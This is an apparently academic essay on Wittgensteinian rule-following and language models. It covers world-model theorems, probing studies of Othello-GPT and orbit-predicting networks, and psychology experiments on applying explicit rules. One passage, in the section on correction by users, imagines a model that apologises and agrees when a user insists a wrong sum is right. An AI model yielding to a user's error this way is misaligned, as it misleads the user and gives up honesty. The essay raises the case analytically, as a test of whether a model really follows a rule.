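His argument does not separate making a mistake from being responsible for its consequences. A seven-year-old who writes 43 after 40 in the "+2" series has made a mistake, even though her parents are responsible for any damage she does. Responsibility for consequences is therefore not a condition for following a rule of arithmetic. Being open to challenge is a more plausible condition, but whether a model can respond to a challenge by giving a reason or withdrawing a claim seems to be a question about behaviour after all.

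Fenoglio also considers models that talk only to one another. Other researchers have found that groups of interacting models settle on shared conventions, and he replies that these become norms only when people take them up. But a human tribe that no outsider has ever met can have rules. If a group of models cannot, it must be because models cannot keep score on one another, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

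### The case for trained networks

Gubelmann (2022) makes the opposite case in *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks*, setting two conditions for understanding a language. A system must perform about as well as people on tasks that we can describe only in linguistic terms, such as translating a sentence correctly. It must also cope with new inputs and adapt to new tasks, which distinguishes understanding from learning by heart. An ape that presses a button marked "banana" fails the first condition, because we can describe its success as getting a banana, without mentioning language.

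Gubelmann's main example was BERT, a network from 2018 that learned by filling in missing words. Adapting it to a test of answering questions about a passage took about one three-thousandth of the computing used for its general training. By December 2022, networks based on it scored 93 on this test, while people scored 89.4. Gubelmann still did not credit such networks with understanding, partly because they made mistakes that no competent speaker would make. For example, BERT completed "A robin is a …" and "A robin is not a …" with almost the same words. It also needed extra training for each task, whereas people switch between tasks as they talk. The leading models of 2026 handle ordinary negation and switch tasks within a single conversation, so by his criteria there is a strong case that they understand language.

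Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar point from Wittgenstein's remark in §199 that to understand a language is to have mastered a technique. He thinks that if mastering a technique is enough, it is very difficult to deny that chatbots understand. He adds that their technique differs from ours as an aeroplane's flight differs from a bird's, and that grasping a thought also involves the commitments we take on when we assert it.

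Gubelmann's two conditions are not enough for rule-following. He writes that if a pupil can continue a series correctly, this "just is what it means to follow the rule". On that view, acting in accord with a rule would be enough to follow it, and Child's parrot would qualify if it kept the series going. Flexibility rules out the parrot, but it does not show that the network treats any answer as a mistake, since the people who built the tests decided what counted as correct. Gubelmann acknowledges that most Wittgenstein scholars may want a kind of normativity that his account leaves out.

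### Correction during training

General text training adjusts a model's weights to make the word that came next in the text more likely. If the text wrongly says that 68 + 57 is 115, training makes 115 more likely. This brings the model closer to what people wrote, including their mistakes, so it would be odd to call it correction by the rule of addition. Post-training comes closer to such correction when it rewards answers for being correct.

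A child's early training, such as a teacher's sharp "No!", works on her before she understands it as correction. So even if a reward only changes a model's weights and the model does not take it as a correction, this way of training does not disqualify it from following a rule. Whether it follows one depends on whether the trained model resembles Pettit's pigeon or his learners, who can treat their own responses as wrong.

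Lyre raises a different doubt, about where the training material comes from. He argues that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, does not play Go by Wittgenstein's standard, because it takes no part in the shared practice of the game. He thinks translation programs do better because they learn from texts by people who take part in a practice, which connects the programs to it indirectly. But AlphaGo first learned from millions of moves by human players, so it has the same kind of connection. Lyre's contrast fits AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, better, because it started from the rules and learned only by playing against itself.

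Language models clearly have the indirect connection, which makes their agreement with human judgments unsurprising but does not make them participants in the practice. A scholar who learns a dead language entirely from inscriptions can follow its grammar even though no native speaker ever corrected her. She can do so partly because she finds and corrects her own errors, which takes more than exposure to the inscriptions.

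### Fixed weights

Because a model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, a user's correction changes only the context. If a lawyer tells a model that "day" means working day in a certain contract, the model can apply this to the next ten clauses. In a new conversation, the model no longer has the explanation unless the software has saved it and supplies it again.

Someone can apparently follow a rule without being lastingly changed by correction. A man whose brain injury prevents him from forming new long-term memories may still play draughts by the rules he learned as a boy. When his opponent objects to an illegal move, he takes it back, and by the next day he has forgotten the game. He is still following the rules. He learned them from people whose corrections had a lasting effect on him, but a model's training also had lasting effects on it.

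Fixed weights also limit a model's part in a practice. Practices change as people carry what they have learned from one encounter into the next. For example, a lawyer who loses an argument about the meaning of "day" may draft all her later contracts differently. A model with fixed weights and no saved notes cannot carry lessons forward like this, so its developers have to train a new version.

### Correction by users

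*Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games*, a short conference paper from 2025, argues that we should look for the social side of a model's meaning in its dialogues with users rather than in its inner layers. In these dialogues, both the user and the model make errors and can help repair misunderstandings. The paper offers no experiments, but its proposal fits Davidson's picture in some cases. A programmer and a model that can both read the same error message can both respond to it, and either can point out that the other has misread it. By contrast, when a user describes his toothache, the model has only his words to respond to.

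Pettit distinguishes finding out what is so from merely falling into line. Suppose a user insists that 68 + 57 is 5. A model that apologises and agrees has fallen into line with the user and abandoned addition. Another model might keep to 125, work through the columns and ask whether the user means something unusual by "+", but give way in a different case where it had forgotten to carry. It would then be treating the rule as the standard for both its own answers and the user's, as Pettit's learners do. But a model could have picked up this behaviour from arguments in its training text, so a single conversation would be weak evidence that it treats the rule this way. Stronger evidence would come from varying the sums, the notation and the user's confidence, and checking whether the model gives way only when it is wrong.

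## Understanding as a stored representation of the world

A correction from other people can affect what a learner does next time only if it makes a lasting change in her. A natural suggestion is that the correction leaves a representation, an inner state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. On this view, someone who understands "The chemist is behind the station" has updated an inner map of the town and can use it to reach the chemist from any direction.

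Wittgenstein once held a view of this kind. As Hopkins explains in *Wittgenstein and the Life of Signs*, his first book, the *Tractatus*, treats a thought as a picture whose parts stand for things, and a spoken sentence gets its meaning from the thought behind it. When Bertrand Russell asked what the parts of a thought were, Wittgenstein answered that he didn't know, and that it "would be a matter of psychology to find out". He later came to think that the life of a sign is its use, but many psychologists and computer scientists have kept looking for the parts of a thought.

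### Explicit, tacit and built-in

Siblinghood is symmetric, meaning that if Jack is Jill's sibling, then Jill is Jack's. A system can represent this fact explicitly, tacitly or by being built in a certain way.

A representation of a fact is explicit if a separate item in the system stands for that fact. A program that answers questions about families might store a list of sentences, including "if x is a sibling of y, then y is a sibling of x". A programmer could point to that sentence or delete it.

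A representation is tacit if what the system has stored makes it act in keeping with the fact, although no separate item states it. Suppose that a neural network receives photographs of two children and has to judge whether they are siblings. To keep the example small, let each photograph consist of only two numbers, x₁ and x₂ for the first child and y₁ and y₂ for the second. The network calculates

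score = a₁₁x₁y₁ + a₁₂x₁y₂ + a₂₁x₂y₁ + a₂₂x₂y₂

and a high score means that they are probably siblings. The four a's are its weights. Swapping the photographs has the same effect as swapping a₁₂ and a₂₁, so the order makes no difference, whatever the photographs, only if those two weights are equal. If the training examples include every pair of children in both orders, training will tend to make them equal. The network then treats siblinghood as symmetric, though none of its weights says so.

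A representation is built in if the design guarantees it, whatever the system learns. For example, if the designer used a single weight for both x₁y₂ and x₂y₁, no amount of training would make the order matter. A network with this design, retrained to judge whether the first child is older than the second, would give the same answer in both orders, and one of the two answers would be wrong.

In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein compares some propositions to hinges, which must stay in place for a door to turn. A historian checking the date of a letter does not also check whether the world existed before she was born. The shared weight is a little like this, because every judgement the network makes depends on it and no example tests it. People's hinges are less fixed than the weight, since Wittgenstein allows that what counts as beyond doubt can change over time.

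The family program could also have symmetry built in. It would then have an operation that turns "Jack is Jill's sibling" into "Jill is Jack's sibling", rather than a stored sentence about siblings in general. Every reasoner needs some operations of this kind, as Lewis Carroll's tortoise shows.

### Fodor's answer to the regress

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in a code of inner representations, and that children learn the words of a public language by connecting them with expressions in this code. Critics asked how anyone understands the code. If understanding it requires another code, the regress of interpretations starts again.

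Fodor replied that computers also use an inner code, and they run without a regress. A programmer types an instruction such as "c = a + b", and a program called a compiler replaces it with instructions in machine code, which are strings of 0s and 1s. This is interpretation in the strict sense. But nothing has to translate the machine code further. In a simple processor, the instruction to add might begin with 0001. These digits are voltages, and engineers have wired the circuits so that this pattern of voltages connects two stored numbers to an adding circuit. The pattern makes the processor add without the processor first having to work out what the pattern means.

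An inner representation can therefore guide action without anything reading it. This is a good answer to the regress, but it does not explain why 0001 stands for addition.

Fodor might say that the pattern stands for addition because it makes the machine add. But the pattern may make an overheated processor do something else, and as Kripke argued about adding machines, this is a fault only because the engineers intended the machine to add. Nobody engineered the brain, so a defender of an inner code needs some other basis for counting what the brain does as correct or faulty.

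Ruth Millikan proposed in 1990 that natural selection can supply a standard for following a rule correctly. Her example is the male hoverfly, which intercepts females by turning through an angle that depends on how fast the female's image crosses his eye. His ancestors reproduced because they turned this way, so a fly that turns differently has failed to do what his mechanism is for, even though no one intended anything and he could not state the rule. A sceptic could object that some quus-like rule also fits every successful chase so far. Millikan answers that only the ordinary rule explains those successes. That is plausible for flies, but it is harder to see how selection could have singled out addition, since people haven't been doing sums long enough to have evolved for it.

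### Kripke and Chomsky

Kripke saw a related difficulty for linguistics. Noam Chomsky holds that speakers can produce and understand new sentences because of the state of a language faculty in the brain, which contains rules that most speakers could not state. In a footnote quoted in McNally and McNally's *Chomsky and Wittgenstein on Linguistic Competence*, Kripke writes that this "seems to give an explanation of the type Wittgenstein would not permit". But he also thinks Wittgenstein would have liked Chomsky's idea that children hear a limited number of sentences and go on to new ones in the way natural to their species, with nothing else making that way inevitable.

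Chomsky thought Kripke's challenge was the most interesting general criticism of his programme, and he devoted a chapter to it in 1986. He replied that people can follow rules without agreeing with those around them. Speakers of a dialect who say "he went to symphony" are following a rule of their own, and even a Robinson Crusoe alone from birth could follow one.

McNally and McNally are not satisfied with Chomsky's theory that a child learning English sets a kind of switch in the language faculty so that verbs come before their objects. They imagine an English speaker who suddenly says "I the book to John gave" and insists that he is going on as before. Perhaps he had set his switch to "verb first, except when talking about books". Everything he said earlier fits both that setting and plain "verb first", so they conclude that Chomsky cannot say which one he had.

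This seems weak as an objection to the science. A brain with the exception would need some mechanism that responds to talk of books, and researchers might find one or find good evidence that there isn't one. But even a complete description of the mechanism would leave open whether the odd sentence was a slip or a correct application of an odd rule. Chomsky doesn't seem to mind, since he says the rules of a person's language entail nothing about what she ought to do. His inner rules are meant to explain how a speaker came to say what she said, not what makes a sentence correct in the sense that interests Kripke.

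### Representing without interpreting

Fodor's processor has an inner representation of what it is to do, but does not interpret that representation. A person can also interpret a sign without representing its rule internally, for instance by looking up the rule each time. Whether a system represents a rule is independent of whether it interprets the sign for that rule, and all four combinations occur.

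| | Replaces the sign with another sign | Responds without replacing the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Has an inner representation of the rule | A clerk remembers that "dependants" means "children under eighteen" and works from that phrase | A calculator runs its stored program for addition when someone presses "+" |
| Has no inner representation of the rule | A tourist looks up every road sign in a booklet and remembers none of them | A thermostat dial turned to 20 moves a contact, and a metal strip touches it when the room is warm |

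The bend of the metal strip in a thermostat may represent the temperature, but nothing in the thermostat represents the rule "heat the room when it is colder than the setting".

The consulting model describes the clerk and the tourist. Learned seeing is compatible with both cells on the right, so finding a representation of a rule in someone's brain is not enough to refute learned seeing. A scientist would also have to find that the person gets from the sign to the action through something that works like the clerk's phrase.

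### Knowing how

Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that intelligent action always starts with a thought about what to do. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he describes a boy learning chess who at first recites the rules to himself or asks for them. Later the boy follows the rules without thinking of them, and may even lose the ability to state them. Ryle argues that the boy's knowledge of how to play cannot consist in considering propositions before he moves. A person can consider propositions intelligently or stupidly, and someone who picks an irrelevant maxim does it stupidly. If every intelligent act required an earlier act of intelligent consideration, the boy would have to complete an endless series of them before he could move a piece.

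Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that people can use knowledge of a fact without considering it. A woman who turns a doorknob and pushes knows that this is how to open the door, but she need not say so to herself. They hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows of some way of riding that it is a way for them to ride. They also deny that knowing how is an ability, since a pianist who has lost both arms may still know how to play.

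But someone can watch a cyclist, know that *this* is a way for her to ride too, and still fall off when she tries. Stanley and Williamson answer that she does not know it under a "practical mode of presentation". They compare her to a man who sees in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire and does not realise that they are his own. He knows the relevant fact, but not in the form that would make him act. The comparison makes the idea intelligible, although critics complain that the practical form is hard to describe without mentioning the ability to ride.

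The outcome of the dispute between Ryle and his opponents has limited bearing on the two models of rule-following, because both sides agree that the boy can play well without consulting anything. They disagree about whether the skill he gained through training is knowledge of facts.

### Skill without inner models

Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that researchers in artificial intelligence were wrong to explain skill by stored facts and rules. With his brother Stuart, he described a learner driver who changes gear at the speed his instructor gave him, and an experienced driver who changes gear by the sound of the engine and the feel of the road. On their account, rules belong mainly to the early stages of learning. They also had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own against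 a slightly weaker master.

The game is decent evidence that Kaplan was not choosing his moves by conscious analysis, but not that his brain contained no representation of chess. He also had the board in front of him. Dreyfus later suggested that past experience could shape a response without the learner storing rules, as in artificial neural networks. On that account, the effects of training lie in something like weights.

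In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks went further and proposed that a robot should use the world as its own model, sensing what it needs when it needs it. A robot called Herbert, built in his laboratory, collected empty drink cans from people's desks without any part of its control system signalling to another that there was a can. One part drove the robot up to things that looked like tables and cans. When another part detected that the wheels had stopped, it extended the arm. When something broke a beam of light between the fingers, the hand closed.

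Herbert worked because the can was there to trigger each step. A robot of this kind could not be sent back for a can it had seen in another room an hour earlier, unless something in it kept a record of the can. David Kirsh raised a similar worry in 1991, in a reply to Brooks called *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*

### The world-model theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cite Brooks's view and prove a limit on it. An agent's policy gives its next action for every goal and every history of events so far. If the agent is good enough at a wide range of many-step goals, anyone who can query its policy can work out how its environment behaves.

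The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which every state can be reached from every other. The probabilities of each action's outcomes stay fixed over time. The agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. It must also be competent, meaning that for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time.

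The result is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Suppose that a robot works in a building with a sticky door, which opens on 70 per cent of pushes. An experimenter asks the robot to push the door ten times, after either switching on a lamp or ringing a bell. If it switches on the lamp, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times. If it rings the bell, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so it does best to choose the more likely outcome. If r is 6, the door will open more than six times with probability 0.65, and an optimal robot rings the bell. If r is 7, the door will open at most seven times with probability 0.62, and the robot switches on the lamp. Because the robot's choice changes between r = 6 and r = 7, the experimenter can infer that the door opens about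 70 per cent of the time.

If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with probability ½ and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.1 with goals of up to 51 steps and at most 0.05 with goals of up to 201 steps. Even if an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, the probability can be recovered to within 0.1, provided the agent maintains that rate for goals of up to 501 steps. The guarantee is poor for rare events. If the probability is 0.01, an optimal agent with goals of up to 101 steps may leave an error of 0.014, which is larger than the probability, so the agent need not have learned much about rare events.

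Richens and colleagues also prove that one can learn nothing about these probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals. To open the door on the next push, the robot has to know which action is most likely to open it, but not how likely that is. Robots like Herbert, which deal with one moment at a time, may therefore not need to store these probabilities.

The competence assumption is demanding. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, and none met the assumption because every agent failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

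*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they see only in part. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent without memory that falls short of optimal cannot keep to any fixed failure rate below 1 once the goals get long enough. They therefore test an agent on one transition at a time, such as what happens when it pushes a particular door, and bound the error for that transition. This is closer to how real agents work, since they are usually good at some things and bad at others. However, the test takes the transition's true probability as an input, so experimenters can use it to check an agent against an environment they already know, but not to learn about an unknown one.

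### Is recoverable the same as represented?

Richens and colleagues call any sufficiently accurate estimate of the probabilities a world model, and by that definition their agents contain one. They add that the theorem does not establish whether an agent uses the model, for instance to plan, or what the agent knows. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, makes the same point about an earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt, which does not establish whether the agent represents the recovered model internally.

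Suppose that the robot's whole policy is a table with one row for each combination of goal and history, and that each row gives an action. The experimenter could work out from the table that the door opens 70 per cent of the time, but no row represents that frequency. Similarly, a forester can work out a tree's age from its rings, but we wouldn't say that the tree believes anything about its age.

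The robot does differ from the tree. If a caretaker oils the door, many rows of the table will guide the robot badly, so in a sense the table was right about the door before and is wrong now. The table therefore seems to represent the door tacitly. But a tacit representation of this kind gives the robot nothing to consult, so the theorem gives little support to the consulting model.

An experimenter could test whether the robot has an explicit representation. If one inner state stood for how often the door opens, she could change that state from 70 to 20 per cent and see whether the robot changed its choices in every task involving the door. In the printed table, she would have to rewrite all those rows one by one.

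### The board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers had already done an experiment like this on a small neural network, but it was about the present state of a board, whereas the theorem is about predicting changes. *MetaOthello* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of world model. The first is an inner representation from which one can reconstruct the present state of the world, and the second predicts how actions will change that state.

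Othello is played with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares and learned to predict the next move. It had no access to the rules or a board, and no information about which squares are next to each other.

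On new games, the trained network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. It had not just memorised games, since another copy that Li and colleagues trained without any games beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still made errors only 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then looked for a representation of the board with a probe, a small separate network trained to extract information from the activity inside a larger one. The probe classified each square as empty, black or white, and at best it misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe misclassified about a quarter. A simpler, linear probe, which can only add up weighted activities, always misclassified at least 20 per cent.

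The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out a weakness in this evidence. The more flexible probe might have computed the board state from information about the moves, in which case the representation of the board would be in the probe rather than in Othello-GPT.

To answer part of this worry, Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe read one square differently, say black instead of white. They then checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 1,000 positions from possible games, it averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it left out. Its predictions from before the change averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the same altered boards. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These impossible positions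 are the more impressive test, because nothing like them can have appeared in the training data.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe does work if it classifies discs as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black or white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the test against a strict baseline, a board on which no disc ever changes colour. The linear probe classified 99 per cent of squares correctly and closed 92 per cent of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. A probe this simple could hardly have computed all those colour changes itself.

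Othello-GPT therefore has an explicit representation of the board that researchers can find, alter square by square and observe in use. Whether it represents the rules is less clear. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game but reaches only 7.1 per cent near the end. Linear probes could also tell illegal moves from legal ones, and could distinguish two kinds of illegal move, placing a disc on an occupied square and placing one that traps nothing. The network's activity thus carries information about whether a move was legal, but this doesn't require the network to have anything that works as a statement of the rules.

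The result also depends on the training games. Cao and colleagues cite work by Keyon Vafa and others on a version of the network trained on championship games. This version sometimes accepted a move after one opening and rejected the same move after another, although both openings led to the same board.

Some readers drew large conclusions from the original Othello-GPT experiment. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that language models build world models, and he linked this to a qualified claim that they understand. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. But a system can reason well with one representation without being able to build another, so the experiment does not show what the network could do with a new task.

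### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested networks on new tasks. Their main example comes from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law applies to falling apples and tides.

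They simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should learn this new task easily, since the force follows from masses and positions.

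Vafa and colleagues trained the network on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to find a formula that matched its answers. The formula bore no resemblance to Newton's. They tried five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

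They ran a similar test on networks trained on Othello. They labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, trained a network on a few of the labels and looked at its guesses for other games. If the network relied on the board, it should have given the same answer for any two games that ended in the same position. A transformer, like Othello-GPT, did so about 70 per cent of the time, no better than a transformer that had never seen Othello. When they trained a network to report the whole board, the board it reported often had some squares wrong but the same legal moves as the real one.

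The probes and the newer test measure different things, so their results need not conflict. A probe tests whether the state of the board can be read from the network's activity, and the interventions showed that this activity guides the next move. The newer test measures whether further learning builds on that representation of the board. Similarly, a commuter may have a good sense of where she is at every point on her usual route but be unable to say which of two shops along it is further north.

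In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure with orbits. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the networks more stable. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read off the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, it was the other way round. They call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian networks made better predictions over many steps.

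The experiment does not fully justify the label "Newtonian". A planet's next position depends on its last two positions and the force on it, so a network given only two positions can hardly predict the third without calculating something close to the force. The sun also had the same mass and position in all of these simulations, so a network could do equally well with a rule that gives the pull at each point around this particular sun. Nothing in its training distinguished that rule from Newton's law.

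## What experiments on people show

The networks that predicted orbits were not given Newton's law, so researchers had to work out afterwards what the networks had learned. With a person, a psychologist can state the rule, have her repeat it and leave it on the desk in front of her. Because she knows the rule, any mistakes she then makes are evidence of how she applies it.

On the consulting model, a person following a rule checks each case against the rule's words. Only the features named in the rule should matter, and two cases that take the same number of checks should be equally easy. On the model of learned seeing, her response depends on her training, including the cases she practised on, so features not named in the rule may affect it too. Both models allow for mistakes, since anyone can misread a rule or lose her place. They differ on whether her mistakes should depend on how closely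 a case resembles the ones she practised on.

### Builders and Diggers

Scott Allen and Lee Brooks tested this in *Specializing the Operation of an Explicit Rule* (1991). They gave people a perfectly reliable rule for sorting drawings of imaginary animals into "Builders" and "Diggers". In the version described by Thibaut and Gelaes in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule* (2006), an animal is a Builder if it has at least two of three features (six legs, an angular body and spots), and otherwise it is a Digger. People first practised on eight animals. Then they saw eight new ones, each identical to an old one except that spots had been added or removed.

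One practice animal has six legs, a round body and no spots, which makes it a Digger. Its twin differs only in having spots, which make it a Builder, so its resemblance to the old Digger is misleading. Another practice animal has two legs, a round body and spots. It and its spotless twin are both Diggers, so the resemblance is helpful. Allen and Brooks found that people were slower or less accurate, or both, with the misleading twins than with the helpful ones, although the rule classifies both kinds perfectly.

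The consulting model can also explain this result, because of a design flaw that Lacroix, Hélie and Larochelle pointed out in 2000. Suppose people check the legs, then the body, then the spots, and stop once they have an answer. Changing the spots moves an animal into the other category only if its legs and body indicate different categories. Every misleading twin therefore takes three checks, one more than any helpful twin. The helpful twins also included all the easiest new animals, those with all three Builder features or none.

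Thibaut and Gelaes removed both advantages. They changed the order of the features in the rule and compared only animals that needed three checks. In their first experiment, 24 students at the University of Liège practised on each of the eight animals five times, with feedback, and then sorted the new ones without it. They could see the rule on a sheet of paper throughout. The effect disappeared. In a second experiment, with 20 students, the twins differed in body shape instead of spots, and the effect was large. Ten other people, shown the drawings for 300 milliseconds, had judged these twins to be closer to the originals in 76 per cent of their choices.

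| Twin differs from the old animal in | Errors, helpful twins | Errors, misleading twins | Time, helpful twins | Time, misleading twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 6% | 10% | 1.52 s | 1.58 s |
| Body shape | 3% | 45% | 1.64 s | 2.27 s |

The times are for correct answers only, and the small differences in the first row could easily be due to chance. Thibaut and Gelaes left the old animals out of the test, apart from four at the start, and they grant that Brooks's original procedure might have produced an effect even with the spots. So the 1991 finding partly holds. Likeness to old cases can mislead people who have the rule in front of them, but only if the likeness is close.

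People had not given up the rule, because anyone who went by likeness alone would have got all the misleading twins wrong. In his doctoral thesis, *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules* (1990), supervised by Brooks, Allen reports that people usually noticed their mistakes at once. When he asked them what had caused these, fewer than half considered the likeness to old animals. Allen suggests that people may have used the rule to monitor their answers. The rule would then work much like Pettit's cowboy, who steps in only when one of his cattle strays.

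Allen found no such effect when he presented the animals as written lists of features. Someone who reads "six legs, round body, spots" has little information besides those features, and may well work through them as the consulting model describes. How a person applies a rule can therefore depend on how the case is presented.

### Features the rule never mentions

In these experiments a twin resembled an old animal partly in features that the rule did mention, so going by likeness made some sense. Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010), in *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, varied only features irrelevant to the rule. In their task, as described in *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017), people learned that a figure belonged to category A if it had a cross in the middle, a curly line on top and upside-down triangles on its sides. They saw 12 examples three times each and then classified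 96 new figures. Half of the new figures obeyed the rule. Independently of that, half shared details with some of the examples, such as a circular body, and the other half had bodies and antennae of shapes that none of the examples had.

People made errors on only 5 to 9 per cent of the figures. But they were faster to recognise that a figure obeyed the rule when it also looked like the examples, and feedback on every answer did not eliminate this difference.

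*Ignore Similarity If You Can* used a computer simulation to test whether people apply the rule to most figures and occasionally go by memory instead. The simulation chose one method or the other for each figure. When it used only the rule, it made about two errors per run and was 5 milliseconds faster on figures that looked familiar. When it used only memory, it was 199 milliseconds faster on them but made 48 errors in 98 trials. Some mixtures of the two methods fitted the results of people who received no feedback. With feedback, however, the simulation learned to avoid the unreliable method and its advantage on familiar figures shrank, whereas people's did not. This is evidence against a simple switch between methods, although the simulation tested only one version of such a switch.

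Hahn and colleagues conclude that the influence of likeness is mandatory and outside conscious control. Allen's thesis gives a reason for caution, because people could restrain that influence when he made likeness conflict with the rule on nearly all the animals.

### The spacing of an equation

The animals were cases for a rule to cover, not signs that people had to take in some way. An experiment by Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, comes closer to the pupil and his "+2", because they varied the look of the signs. They asked undergraduates whether equations were true for all values of the letters, after reminding them that multiplication comes before addition. One of the equations was false, and it can be spaced in two ways:

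w+n × r+k = r+k × w+n

w + n×r + k = r + k×w + n

Let w = 1, n = 2, r = 3 and k = 4. The left side is 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 and the right side is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, so the equation is false whatever the spacing. But the first spacing can lead readers to add before multiplying. The left side then becomes (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) and the right side becomes (3 + 4) × (1 + 2). Both equal 21, so the equation seems true.

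In half of the equations, adding first would give the wrong verdict, as it does here. In the other half, the order made no difference. For example, a + b × c + d = d + c × b + a is true either way. These equations served as a control, because if odd spacing merely distracted people or made them lose their place, it should have harmed their performance on both kinds.

Fifty-one undergraduates each judged 240 equations, mixed with 60 others meant to discourage shortcuts. Landy and Goldstone left out seven who scored below 60 per cent on evenly spaced equations. Among the remaining 44, spacing changed accuracy by only 2 percentage points when the order of operations did not matter. When it did matter, they were right 93.7 per cent of the time with helpful spacing and about 55 per cent with misleading spacing, which is close to chance. All but one did better with helpful spacing.

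The students learned after each answer whether it was right. The influence of spacing weakened during the session, but a 14-point difference remained at the end. Some students realised that the spacing had affected them, while others believed they had kept to the standard order throughout.

The students might have read the gaps as brackets. Landy and Goldstone tried three other ways of grouping symbols, some of which look much less like brackets. They drew ovals around pairs of terms, used compound terms with similar shapes, and chose letters that are neighbours in the alphabet. In a + p × q + z the neighbours are multiplied, and in r + s × b + c they are added. Of 65 people, 36 did better when the neighbouring letters matched the correct order of operations, 14 did worse, and 15 showed no difference. The effect of the letters was much smaller than that of spacing, but it is hard to explain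 by imagined brackets.

For most rules, a defender of the consulting model could fairly reply that spacing interferes with reading the equation, and that people then apply the rule correctly to what they think they have read. This reply doesn't work for "multiply before you add", because that rule is itself about how to group the symbols, and a person who groups them by their spacing is using the spacing instead of the rule. Landy and Goldstone propose that people begin with the groups they see and break these down into single symbols only when they need to. They regard this as an addition to theories of step-by-step reasoning rather than a refutation of them.

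It is less clear how much of this seeing is learned. People see things that are close together as a group without being taught to. But experience may have taught the students to trust such groups in algebra, because the spacing on a page usually agrees with the rule. In a companion study, *Formal notations are diagrams*, Landy and Goldstone found that people writing expressions leave less space around a multiplication sign than around a plus sign. Spacing affects calculation as well as judgements about equations, since people working out sums like 2 + 3 × 4 tend to start with the numbers that are closer together.

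Teachers can also train the eye on purpose. In 2010 Philip Kellman, Christine Massey and Ji Son reported on software that gave pupils many quick trials in which they picked out which of several equations was a legitimate rearrangement of another. The pupils did not solve any equations during this practice, but afterwards they solved them much faster. They already knew the rules of algebra, so the natural explanation is that they had become better at seeing where the rules apply.

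### Rules that people apply at once

The same body of research contains good evidence for the consulting model. All 12 of the examples that Hahn and colleagues used obeyed the rule, so nobody had practised rejecting a figure. People still made few errors when rejecting figures that broke the rule and accepting figures that obeyed it but had shapes they had never seen. Judging by likeness to the examples would have given them the right answer only half the time, so their accuracy makes sense only if they were using the instruction.

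People also find abstract patterns without being told them. In *Songbirds and humans apply different strategies in a sound sequence discrimination task*, people and birds learned to respond to some sequences of three sounds and not to others. The sequences differed in whether the first or last sound was repeated. When new sounds followed the same patterns, 11 of the 16 people kept responding according to the pattern, and none of the birds did. Most of the 11 could describe the pattern, but some who reported no such rule still gave responses that fit it.

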